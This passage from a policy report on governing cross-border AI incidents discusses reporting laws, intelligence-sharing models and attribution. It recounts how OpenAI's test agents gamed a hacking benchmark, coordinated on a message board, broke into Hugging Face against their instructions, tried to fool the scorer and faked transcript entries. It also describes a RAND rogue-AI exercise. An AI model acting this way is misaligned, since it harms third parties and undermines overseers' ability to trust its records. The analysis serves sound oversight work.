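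6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can end in "escalate", meaning that governments need to coordinate, in "alert", meaning that they should share information or offer help, or in "discard". The researchers then took ten incidents through the chart:

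| Incident | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude for espionage | Cyber | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexual deepfakes in huge numbers | Manipulation | Escalate |
| ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Manipulation | Escalate |
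| A Russian network plants false stories in AI training data | Manipulation | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Multi-agent | Alert |
| An agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Loss of control | Alert |
| Police stop an alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Weapons | Discard |
| Israel's army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Military | Discard |
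| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a future school shooter | Public safety | Discard |

These results provide fairly little evidence about whether the chart works, because its designers chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves, with no independent verdict for comparison. The designers accept that other assessors might decide differently. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored three out of five in several categories of harm but never reached the threshold of four. Both ended in "escalate" only because the researchers grouped many small harms together.

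The case of the agent that went after the programmer is the only one in the set that the researchers class as loss of control. Loss of control is on the list for immediate escalation, yet this incident produced only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. It is hard to establish that a developer has lost control of an agent when nobody knows who the developer is, so this trigger may be least dependable for rogue AI with no owner to ask.

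The paper is more convincing about the existing laws. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU's Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, and that SB 53's rule on deception is the only clear exception. (The EU code's five-day rule is arguably another, though it rests on the Act's definition.) A developer can see that somebody has copied a model's weights but usually cannot see what the copy does afterwards, while staff at a hospital with broken computers can see the damage but do not know which model caused it. If the law requires a report only from someone who knows both the model and the damage, it is quite possible that nobody will ever have to report the incident.

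The flow chart would have covered the Medicare breach better than either law. An AI plainly caused the breach, it crossed a border, and it revealed a weakness that showed up again in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those facts would qualify it for an alert as a near miss, and possibly for more if officials treated the summer's break-ins as a cluster. No binding AI rule the researchers examined requires developers to report near misses.

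### Why companies know first and may keep quiet

The first person to learn of a disease outbreak is usually a doctor or laboratory worker, often a public employee, and the health ministry can test samples itself. In the known AI incidents, the evidence was in a company's logs. PM&C says that developers have the best view of what their models do, and Gomez and colleagues add that developers also have the least institutional incentive to report it.

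Companies have sometimes disclosed incidents voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, and Meta disclosed a similar case on 6 August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses when to do it and whom to tell first. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another, although it was unclear how they used the agreement.

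Australia's response to OpenAI may discourage other companies from reporting incidents. Within two weeks of the e-mail, the Australian government had set up a taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether to involve the federal police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the company's chief strategy officer answering to lawmakers on 6 October. OpenAI deserved much of this, unlike South Africa, which had done nothing wrong but faced flight bans after it reported Omicron. Even so, a company that finds a similar entry in its logs now has a reason to consult its lawyers before it tells a government.

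Aviation deals with this by keeping efforts to learn from mistakes separate from punishment. Accident investigators look into near misses to prevent accidents, and in the United States pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported promptly. Who receives the reports matters, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats regulatory and non-regulatory agencies as different options.

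The Australian review, by contrast, calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". The two aims are compatible if the heavy penalty is for hiding an incident or reporting it late, and a prompt report counts in the company's favour. Victims could still claim compensation. Developers would then have good reason to report incidents they expected to be discovered, but less reason to report those they thought would go unnoticed, as the June 2026 incident did in Australia.

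### What one government owes another

Even a perfect domestic reporting law would inform only the developer's own government. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies define reportable events in advance and promptly notify a government agency, which would help to contain the incident. The proposal is modelled on American rules for aviation, life sciences and nuclear power. A further obligation is needed to warn other countries, and nuclear safety has had one since 1986.

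Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no one abroad. Two days later, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials worked out from the wind that it came from the east, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. States then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards. They adopted it on 26 September 1986, and it took effect a month later.

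The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, of the accident's time, place and nature. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Each party names a contact point available around the clock.

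Three features of the duty to report nuclear accidents would suit AI better than the present reporting laws do. The duty applies once a release is likely, even if no one has been harmed. It covers private companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as government reactors. The warning goes to the countries in danger, whereas under the EU's AI Act and SB 53, reports go to the domestic regulator.

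Annex 2 of the health regulations gives officials four questions to work through, but the nuclear convention has no comparable test for which releases matter to another state's safety. The state that has the accident makes the first judgment. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, at levels too low to threaten health there. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied there had been an accident and notified nobody.

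That episode and Chernobyl also show that the convention can rely on other countries' instruments to detect radiation that drifts across borders. A government that hides a large accident can therefore expect to be found out. An AI agent's intrusion also leaves traces, but they are in the logs of a server whose owner may not be checking them.

The convention assumes that a government knows what happens in its nuclear plants, because it licenses and inspects them. No government knows as much about what happens at AI developers. If the convention had covered AI in August 2026, the United States would have had to warn Australia as soon as it knew of the breach, but would have had no duty to warn if it did not know. An AI treaty would therefore need to require each government to make its developers report incidents to it, and preferably to let them warn the victim's government at the same time.

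### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a smaller step. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The arrangement sets no threshold or deadline for using the channel and provides no way to verify what the other side reports. Either government could learn of an escaped model and not report it without violating the arrangement.

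The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but the reported outcomes do not fill the gaps in the incident channel. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America could not find it in any written statement from the talks.

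A communication channel alone is still useful when one government might mistake an AI accident for an attack by another. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. Beijing might think the US government was responsible, and an early call from Washington with technical details could stop the two governments from retaliating over an accident. Washington would have its own reason to make that call. It would have much less reason to disclose that an American laboratory has lost control of a model that has so far done nothing in China, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage.

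### Reporting in the three test cases

A duty to report can work well when an AI agent has a known owner, and most of what it needs is ordinary lawmaking. Unauthorized access or a loss of control should trigger the duty, regardless of the damage, and the reporting deadline should be counted from discovery. The victim's government needs a contact point with staff who can recognize such a report. The duty would also have to cover customers, because a developer can monitor agents that run on its own servers, but a company that runs a downloaded open model on its own machines may be the only one able to see what the agent does.

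If a copy is running without an operator, reporting depends heavily on whether the developer noticed it escape. A developer that sees its weights leaving has information that may never be available again, and SB 53 lets it withhold that information until someone is hurt. If the developer misses the escape, governments will depend on tips from cloud companies and victims, who would need their own duty to report, or at least legal protection for passing on a suspicion.

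If an AI's copies could sustain themselves, reporting would become more like disease surveillance. After the first alarm, governments would learn nothing new from another report that the AI had crossed a border, because that would always be true. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem with continuous harms and suggest treating them as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on what to count, measuring the normal level, and raising the alarm when it changes. For a spreading AI, governments might count the servers found each day and measure how long the copies take to replace them. Countries would have to pool these figures even though they run their own networks and distrust one another's motives, and a country that found copies on military or intelligence systems would be reluctant to include them.

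## How states share intelligence with governments they distrust

A warning that an AI has escaped is of limited use without technical details, which are often what the sender most wants to keep secret. A list of the servers that the AI uses may reveal that an intelligence agency was already watching them. An account of how it entered a power company's network describes a weakness that other attackers could use. A developer that explains how to recognize its model may reveal something about how it built the model. Allies can tolerate these risks, but rivals find them much harder to accept. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so they have the most information to share with each other, but they also have strong reasons to withhold it.

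Four existing arrangements get governments or scientists to share sensitive material despite distrust, mostly by limiting how much of it the receiver sees or what the receiver can do with it.

### Intelligence allies and originator control

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange intercepted communications and other intelligence in a partnership known as the Five Eyes, which grew out of a British-American agreement of 1946. Under a rule called originator control, an agency that receives a report may not pass it on without the consent of the agency that supplied it. If Britain gives Canada an intercepted message and Canada wants to use it to warn Brazil, it has to ask Britain first. Britain may then approve a version that leaves out how the message was obtained.

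The Canadian Security Intelligence Service has said that it has relationships with more than 300 foreign agencies in about 150 countries and territories, so intelligence sharing extends far beyond the Five Eyes alliance. The figure does not show how much they share, and agencies do not publish how many reports they exchange.

A supplier can do little to enforce the rule except share less next time, and the rule does not address inaccurate information. Canadian police gave American agencies files on Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without the usual written restrictions and with inaccurate claims about links to Islamic extremists. American officials detained Arar in New York in September 2002 and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian judicial inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on the police information.

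Asking for consent also takes time. To respond to a fast-moving AI, allies would probably have to agree in advance on a few kinds of information, such as server addresses, that any recipient may pass on immediately without asking.

### Interpol's notices and databases

Interpol connects the police of 196 countries, including many whose governments are hostile to one another. Each country has a national bureau, usually a division of its police force. A bureau can ask headquarters to issue a red notice, which is a request to find a wanted person and hold them for extradition. A task force checks the request before headquarters sends it to every member. A bureau can also send a request called a "diffusion" directly to some or all of the other bureaus. According to Freedom for Eurasia, a human rights group, headquarters routinely checks red notices before they go out, but not diffusions.

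Interpol members also put fingerprints, records of stolen passports and other police data into shared databases. The country that supplies a record still owns it and can stop particular countries from seeing it. Shared records are useful only if someone checks them. No one had checked Interpol's database when two passengers boarded Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in March 2014 with stolen passports that were listed in it.

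Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters, and requires it to respect human rights. In 2024 it issued a record 15,548 red notices, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*, and refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions. NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* reports that 194 of those broke the ban on political and similar matters and 111 broke the human rights rule. The other 2,157 failed for reasons such as missing information. Political abuse therefore accounts for a small share of the notices and diffusions Interpol refused or cancelled, but these figures don't include abuse it failed to detect.

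Interpol's checks miss some unjustified requests. Its separate complaints commission removed at least 322 notices in 2024 that it considered unjustified, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026). The leaked files, which the BBC and the French outlet Disclose published in January 2026, show Russia using Interpol to pursue political opponents, businessmen and journalists. One of them, Igor Pestrikov, had left Russia after refusing to sell metal products to buyers the government had chosen. He could not rent a flat during the two years that a diffusion against him was active. Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026) counts nearly 3,500 red notices from Tajikistan, a country of about 10 million people, out of some 86,000 worldwide.

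The task force has few staff to check this volume of notices and diffusions. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* puts its staff at 45, which comes to about 345 red notices each in 2024, not counting diffusions. Stricter checks on notices may also push abuse into the direct messages that bureaus can use to trace people. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (2026) argues that a recent rule change leaves those messages effectively without oversight unless headquarters is copied in or someone complains.

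### Tracing terrorist money through bank messages

After the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury began to order Swift, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks, to hand over messages stored in the United States. Swift moved its European data to Europe in 2010, so the Treasury needed the EU's agreement. The procedure since then has four steps:

1. About once a month, the Treasury asks for certain types of message from certain regions, and sends its reasons to Europol, the EU's police agency.
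2. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible. If it approves, Swift must send the data.
3. A Treasury analyst searches the data, after entering a reason to connect the target with terrorism. Overseers appointed by Swift and the European Commission can block any search.
4. The Treasury sends leads to the governments concerned. European authorities can also ask it to run a search for them.

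The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches, of which the overseers questioned 697 and blocked 114 as too broad. European authorities made 508 requests and received 47,845 leads. That total is weak evidence of how useful the leads were, and the Treasury complained that it often got no feedback on them.

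Europol's first checks were poor. Its data protection watchdog found that the first four American requests were nearly identical and too abstract to verify, according to the European Parliament's *SWIFT implementation report* (2011). American officials had also given Europol staff reasons for the requests orally, and the watchdog could not find out what they were. By 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor judged that Europol handled the checks well overall, according to Statewatch's *Report on the inspection of Europol's compliance with Article 4*.

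A more serious complaint arose in 2013, when reports alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was secretly taking Swift data outside the agreement. The European Parliament voted to suspend the agreement, but the Commission kept it after Washington gave written assurances, and members of parliament asked for proof without getting it, according to Finextra's *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government following assurances*. Europol and the overseers could examine only data shared under the agreement, so even better checks could not have shown whether the allegation was true.

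The European reviewers also worked under a form of originator control. They signed non-disclosure agreements, read some documents only at the Treasury, and let the Treasury check their report for secrets before publication. The Commission says these restrictions did not hamper the review, but the public has to trust the reviewers about material that only they have seen.

### Virus sequences and GISAID

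Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO in 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. The government argued that Indonesians might never be able to afford the vaccine. GISAID, a database launched the following year, was a response to that dispute. A laboratory that uploads a virus's genetic sequence to GISAID keeps its rights in the data. Other scientists can download the sequence if they register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratory, try to collaborate with it, and not pass the data to anyone who has not registered.

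GISAID's terms led many laboratories to share data they would not have put in a fully open database. By 2023 they had uploaded more than 15 million coronavirus genomes. GISAID protects contributors' credit but does not guarantee them vaccines or money, so states are still negotiating over benefits under the Pandemic Agreement.

Protecting the contributor can also obstruct an investigation. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded to GISAID genetic sequences from swabs taken in the Wuhan seafood market linked to the first COVID-19 cases. Foreign scientists who downloaded them found genetic material from raccoon dogs, a possible host of the virus, in samples that also contained the virus. The contributors then had the sequences removed from view. When the foreign scientists published their analysis, GISAID accused them of breaking its terms and briefly suspended their accounts. The journal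 *Science* reported that year that other researchers had also lost access, and that outsiders could find out little about who governed the database.

### What governments would have to share about a rogue AI

Governments might need any of six kinds of information to find and stop a rogue AI, and these differ widely in what sharing them would expose.

| Information | Model weights | Trade secrets | Exploitable flaws |
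|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of intrusion, such as server addresses and commands | Safe | Mostly safe | Exposed until the victim fixes the flaw |
| A digital fingerprint of the weights file | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Test questions that identify a model by its answers | Safe | Partly exposed | Exposed, since a copy could learn to answer differently |
| The weights, for direct comparison | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
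| Server and payment records | Safe | Customers' business exposed | Mostly safe |
| Results of safety tests | Safe | Exposed, especially before release | Exposed if they include ways around safeguards |

Signs of intrusion, such as lists of hostile servers, are the easiest intelligence to share. Like the pirate positions that rival navies exchanged off Somalia, they usually help everyone and reveal little about the sender. Cybersecurity teams already exchange such lists in standard formats. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, expected AI to change the speed and volume of attacks more than their nature, which suggests that those formats would still work. But they were considering people who use AI as a weapon, and a rogue AI might change servers faster than governments can circulate a list.

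The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A cloud company can use it to check for an exact copy of a model, and no one can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The hash no longer matches if anyone, including the AI, changes a single number in the file. Investigators would then have to query the suspected copy or compare its weights with the original. The developer could do the comparison itself and report only whether the two match, much as the Treasury searches bank data and returns leads, but the other government would have to trust the developer's report.

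Server and payment records would show who rented a machine and how they paid. They would also identify customers who have nothing to do with the case, and perhaps a foreign intelligence service that rents servers from the same company. Police can already use the Budapest Convention's 24/7 network to ask for such records to be preserved.

Test results are the hardest to classify. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that national AI institutes ask whether a piece of information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a powerful model. Definitions of AI incidents and standards for tests raise little concern on either count. Detailed test methods need case-by-case decisions, because instructions for drawing out a dangerous ability also help people who want to use it. Thurnherr would not give the wider network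 of institutes pre-release test results or detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading developers, since such reports could show thieves how to steal a model. This restriction would often cover an account of how a model escaped. Thurnherr leaves room for sharing less detailed versions and for sharing with individual allies.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that current methods do not adequately protect both sides, especially the evaluator.

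### What the AI institutes and the two great powers share in 2026

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments set up in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

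The members mostly share methods. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint test of AI agents, published in July 2025, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. By the time the members met in Seoul a year later, they had completed their first guidance on good practice, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. This groundwork is useful because the Japanese institute can learn little from a British result if the two institutes measure different things. However, it does not oblige any member to tell the others what it finds.

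Canada's institute has gone furthest in describing who should see which information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute's post on a Canadian government website, recommends openness by default, but advises keeping methods for defeating a model's safeguards from the public and sending them securely to the developer or to bodies such as the network's members. The leading companies have outlined similar tiers of access for biological tests. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes a much more demanding arrangement, in which a standing network of institutes, including China's, would make binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border.

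Washington and Beijing have only begun to talk about testing. In November 2026 Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government has announced an exchange of test results. Both governments know that safety talks also yield intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), which Chinese officials can also read, reports that former American officials recommended the talks because they offered insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

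Letting the other side test a model directly would be harder still, because testing resembles distillation, the practice of copying a model by training another on its output. Both involve sending the model many questions and recording the answers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless. Even two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models earlier that year, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

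Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok quote, argues that an alert system needs no strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. That is plausible for sharing server addresses and hashes, but much less so for test results, which can show a rival where it is behind.

### Which design fits which case

When the AI has a known owner, most of the evidence is in one company's records. The Medicare breach involved two Five Eyes allies, but the alliance made no visible difference, because intelligence agencies can pass on only what they know. A procedure like the one for bank data would suit these cases better. The victim's government would send the suspicious addresses and times, the developer would search its logs, and an overseer would check the search. But even though the EU and the United States are allies, they argued for years over who should check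 the searches of bank data, and OpenAI would probably not let China station an official in its offices to review searches of its logs.

When a rogue AI copy has no operator, the first step is to alert every country that might be hosting it. A notice similar to Interpol's could give the hash of the copy's file and its known addresses, and ask countries to look for it. Governments would be tempted to abuse these notices, for example by claiming that an exiled newspaper's server hosts a rogue AI. Including a hash makes this harder, because the hosting company can look for the file before it switches anything off. Behavioural evidence would be easier to fake. The body that circulates the notices would also have to check both formal notices and direct messages between governments within hours.

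Responding to a self-sustaining AI would require continuous contributions from many companies and laboratories, like those GISAID receives, under terms that protect whoever reports first. In an emergency, the terms would have to prevent contributors from withdrawing evidence that others were using to find copies of the AI. Bank records might show how the AI pays for its servers, but Swift data would miss payments in cryptocurrency. Even among the 508 European requests about suspected terrorists, 202 searches found nothing, perhaps in some cases because the target did not use the formal financial system.

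A capable AI might read whatever its pursuers share and change its behaviour accordingly, which a virus cannot do with the data on GISAID. The US Treasury already refuses to publish how much bank data it receives, because it fears terrorists would work out which regions and types of message to avoid. Registration under real names would be a weak defence against an AI. The agent in the British test invented several people to win over one programmer. Governments would have to keep the best methods for recognizing copies of the AI within a small group, and the cloud companies and poorer countries outside that group would be less able to find copies on their own servers.

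## How to establish that an AI, and not a person or a state, caused the harm

Governments that learn of an attack need to know whether it came from a criminal, another government or an AI that nobody controls. When an AI is involved, investigators have to find out which model acted, on whose computers, and whether a person directed it. Someone then has to decide who is legally responsible. If a model from an American company ran on German servers under a Russian officer's orders, Russia would be responsible. But the same model could run on the same servers without anyone's orders, and the victim's logs might look much the same.

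### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on how to answer the first two questions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

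On 8 July one of these agents left a request for help on a shared internal service, and others turned the service into a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that OpenAI invited to investigate.

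Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks, so they did not need Hugging Face for the answers. They attacked it mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program, which they believed would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version did not check this.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission |
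| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI's staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, which they then rebuild |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
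| 19 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |

Hugging Face knew that an AI had attacked it before it knew whose AI it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, which pointed to autonomous agents. The company could not tell which model powered them, or whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked into attacking or a freely downloadable one. It reported the attack to the police.

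OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone was not enough to identify the agents, because a hacker could have taken over the server and attacked from there. Without the alert inside OpenAI on 19 July, Hugging Face might have spent much longer looking for a human intruder.

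### How investigators ruled out a human director

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The outside investigators had seven questions to answer. None was directly about whether a person had intervened, but the investigators' findings are relevant to that in several ways.

They found that all or nearly all of the attacking agents had started with an ExploitGym task. Under the instructions, an agent could use only the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else, so attacking another company violated them. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some recognized the conflict. One noted that its instructions were to "exploit target, not external HF" (Hugging Face). Agents joined the attack anyway because they thought it would help the group.

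To check who was writing the messages, the investigators also picked 100 at random, looked for the agent behind each one, and estimated that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Any orders from a person would have had to be in the small remainder. An OpenAI employee would also likely have had little motive to give them, since an employee who wanted to know how the scoring program worked could probably have asked a colleague.

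Some of the evidence does not depend on OpenAI. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. The agents also copied passwords and some of the company's code, but a spy or a thief with that much access would probably have looked at more customer data.

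Together, this evidence makes a hidden human director very unlikely, but most of it came from OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators could examine and supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts they read. They spent six days at its offices, but could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, although they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out. Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but they admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

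The agents had also tampered with the evidence, faking entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, so the public has to rely on the independent firms' description of it.

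No team of people could have read all this material in the time available. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also under suspicion, because about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on it. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

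Hugging Face also used AI for its analysis, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A government could lose time in the same way if it waits until an emergency to choose its tools. Using models from at least two developers would also help it avoid relying on a model alone to investigate that model's own actions.

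Wijk and colleagues worked under favourable conditions, because OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of finding the match, kept detailed records and let outsiders read them. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien contrast the case with a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign made public in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude carried out most of the operations in that campaign by itself, but people directed and supervised it. The two kinds of attack could look alike to a victim who sees only fast, automated commands.

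### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on how much it matters to a government whether an AI, a person or a state caused the harm. RAND, an American research organization, ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. The players were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

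In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

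All four groups argued in the first half over who the attacker was and whether China was involved. They wanted very different responses depending on the answer:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before it spread.

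The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so the players highly valued the ability to attribute an AI attack quickly, trace an agent to its origin or owner, and tell an accident from an intentional attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised.

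An exercise like this can show how officials reason but not what they would do under real pressure, and all the players considered the problem from Washington's point of view. The scenario also makes the problem easier by giving the players a definite answer after a week. OpenAI identified its agents a week after Hugging Face locked them out, but only because its own alarm happened to go off. A government might have to choose between confronting China and cooperating with it while the evidence still fits both a Chinese attack and a rogue AI.

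### When a state answers for what an AI does

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles that contains most of the rules on when a state is responsible. The injured state has to show that the conduct was the other state's own and that it broke one of that state's obligations. The articles were written with people in mind, so lawyers have to work out how they apply to a machine that nobody was directing.

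Under the simplest rule, a state is responsible for the official acts of its organs, such as the army, the intelligence services and the ministries, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. Suppose a military AI agent hacks a hospital that no officer told it to attack. The agent is not an official, but the officers who launched it are, and it would be strange if the state were not responsible when it would be for a soldier who disobeyed orders. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers responsibility at an earlier stage, when a state develops or buys a system without ensuring that it complies with international law.

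The state might plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance materially impossible. A state cannot use this excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. Since the summer of 2026, a government that releases a hacking agent would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent going beyond its orders.

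A state also answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the World Court found that the United States had financed, armed and trained the Contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses, which would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" of an organized armed group, meaning that the state supports the group and helps plan its activities in general. The World Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007 and kept its own.

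The choice between the two tests could decide a case about AI. Suppose a government pays a company to map foreign power grids with AI agents, and one agent switches off a grid on its own initiative. Under the effective control test, the victim would have to show that the government controlled the operation that cut the power, but nobody controlled it. Overall control of the programme would be much easier to prove. Even under the effective control test, the victim could argue that the blackout was incidental to a mission the government had ordered, and a court might agree. *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, a note by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, warns that states may escape responsibility for harmful AI operations that they financed or benefited from.

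When a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign system during the company's own work, the company's government is not responsible under either the state-organ test or the direction test. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and the United States did not direct the agents that entered Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal.

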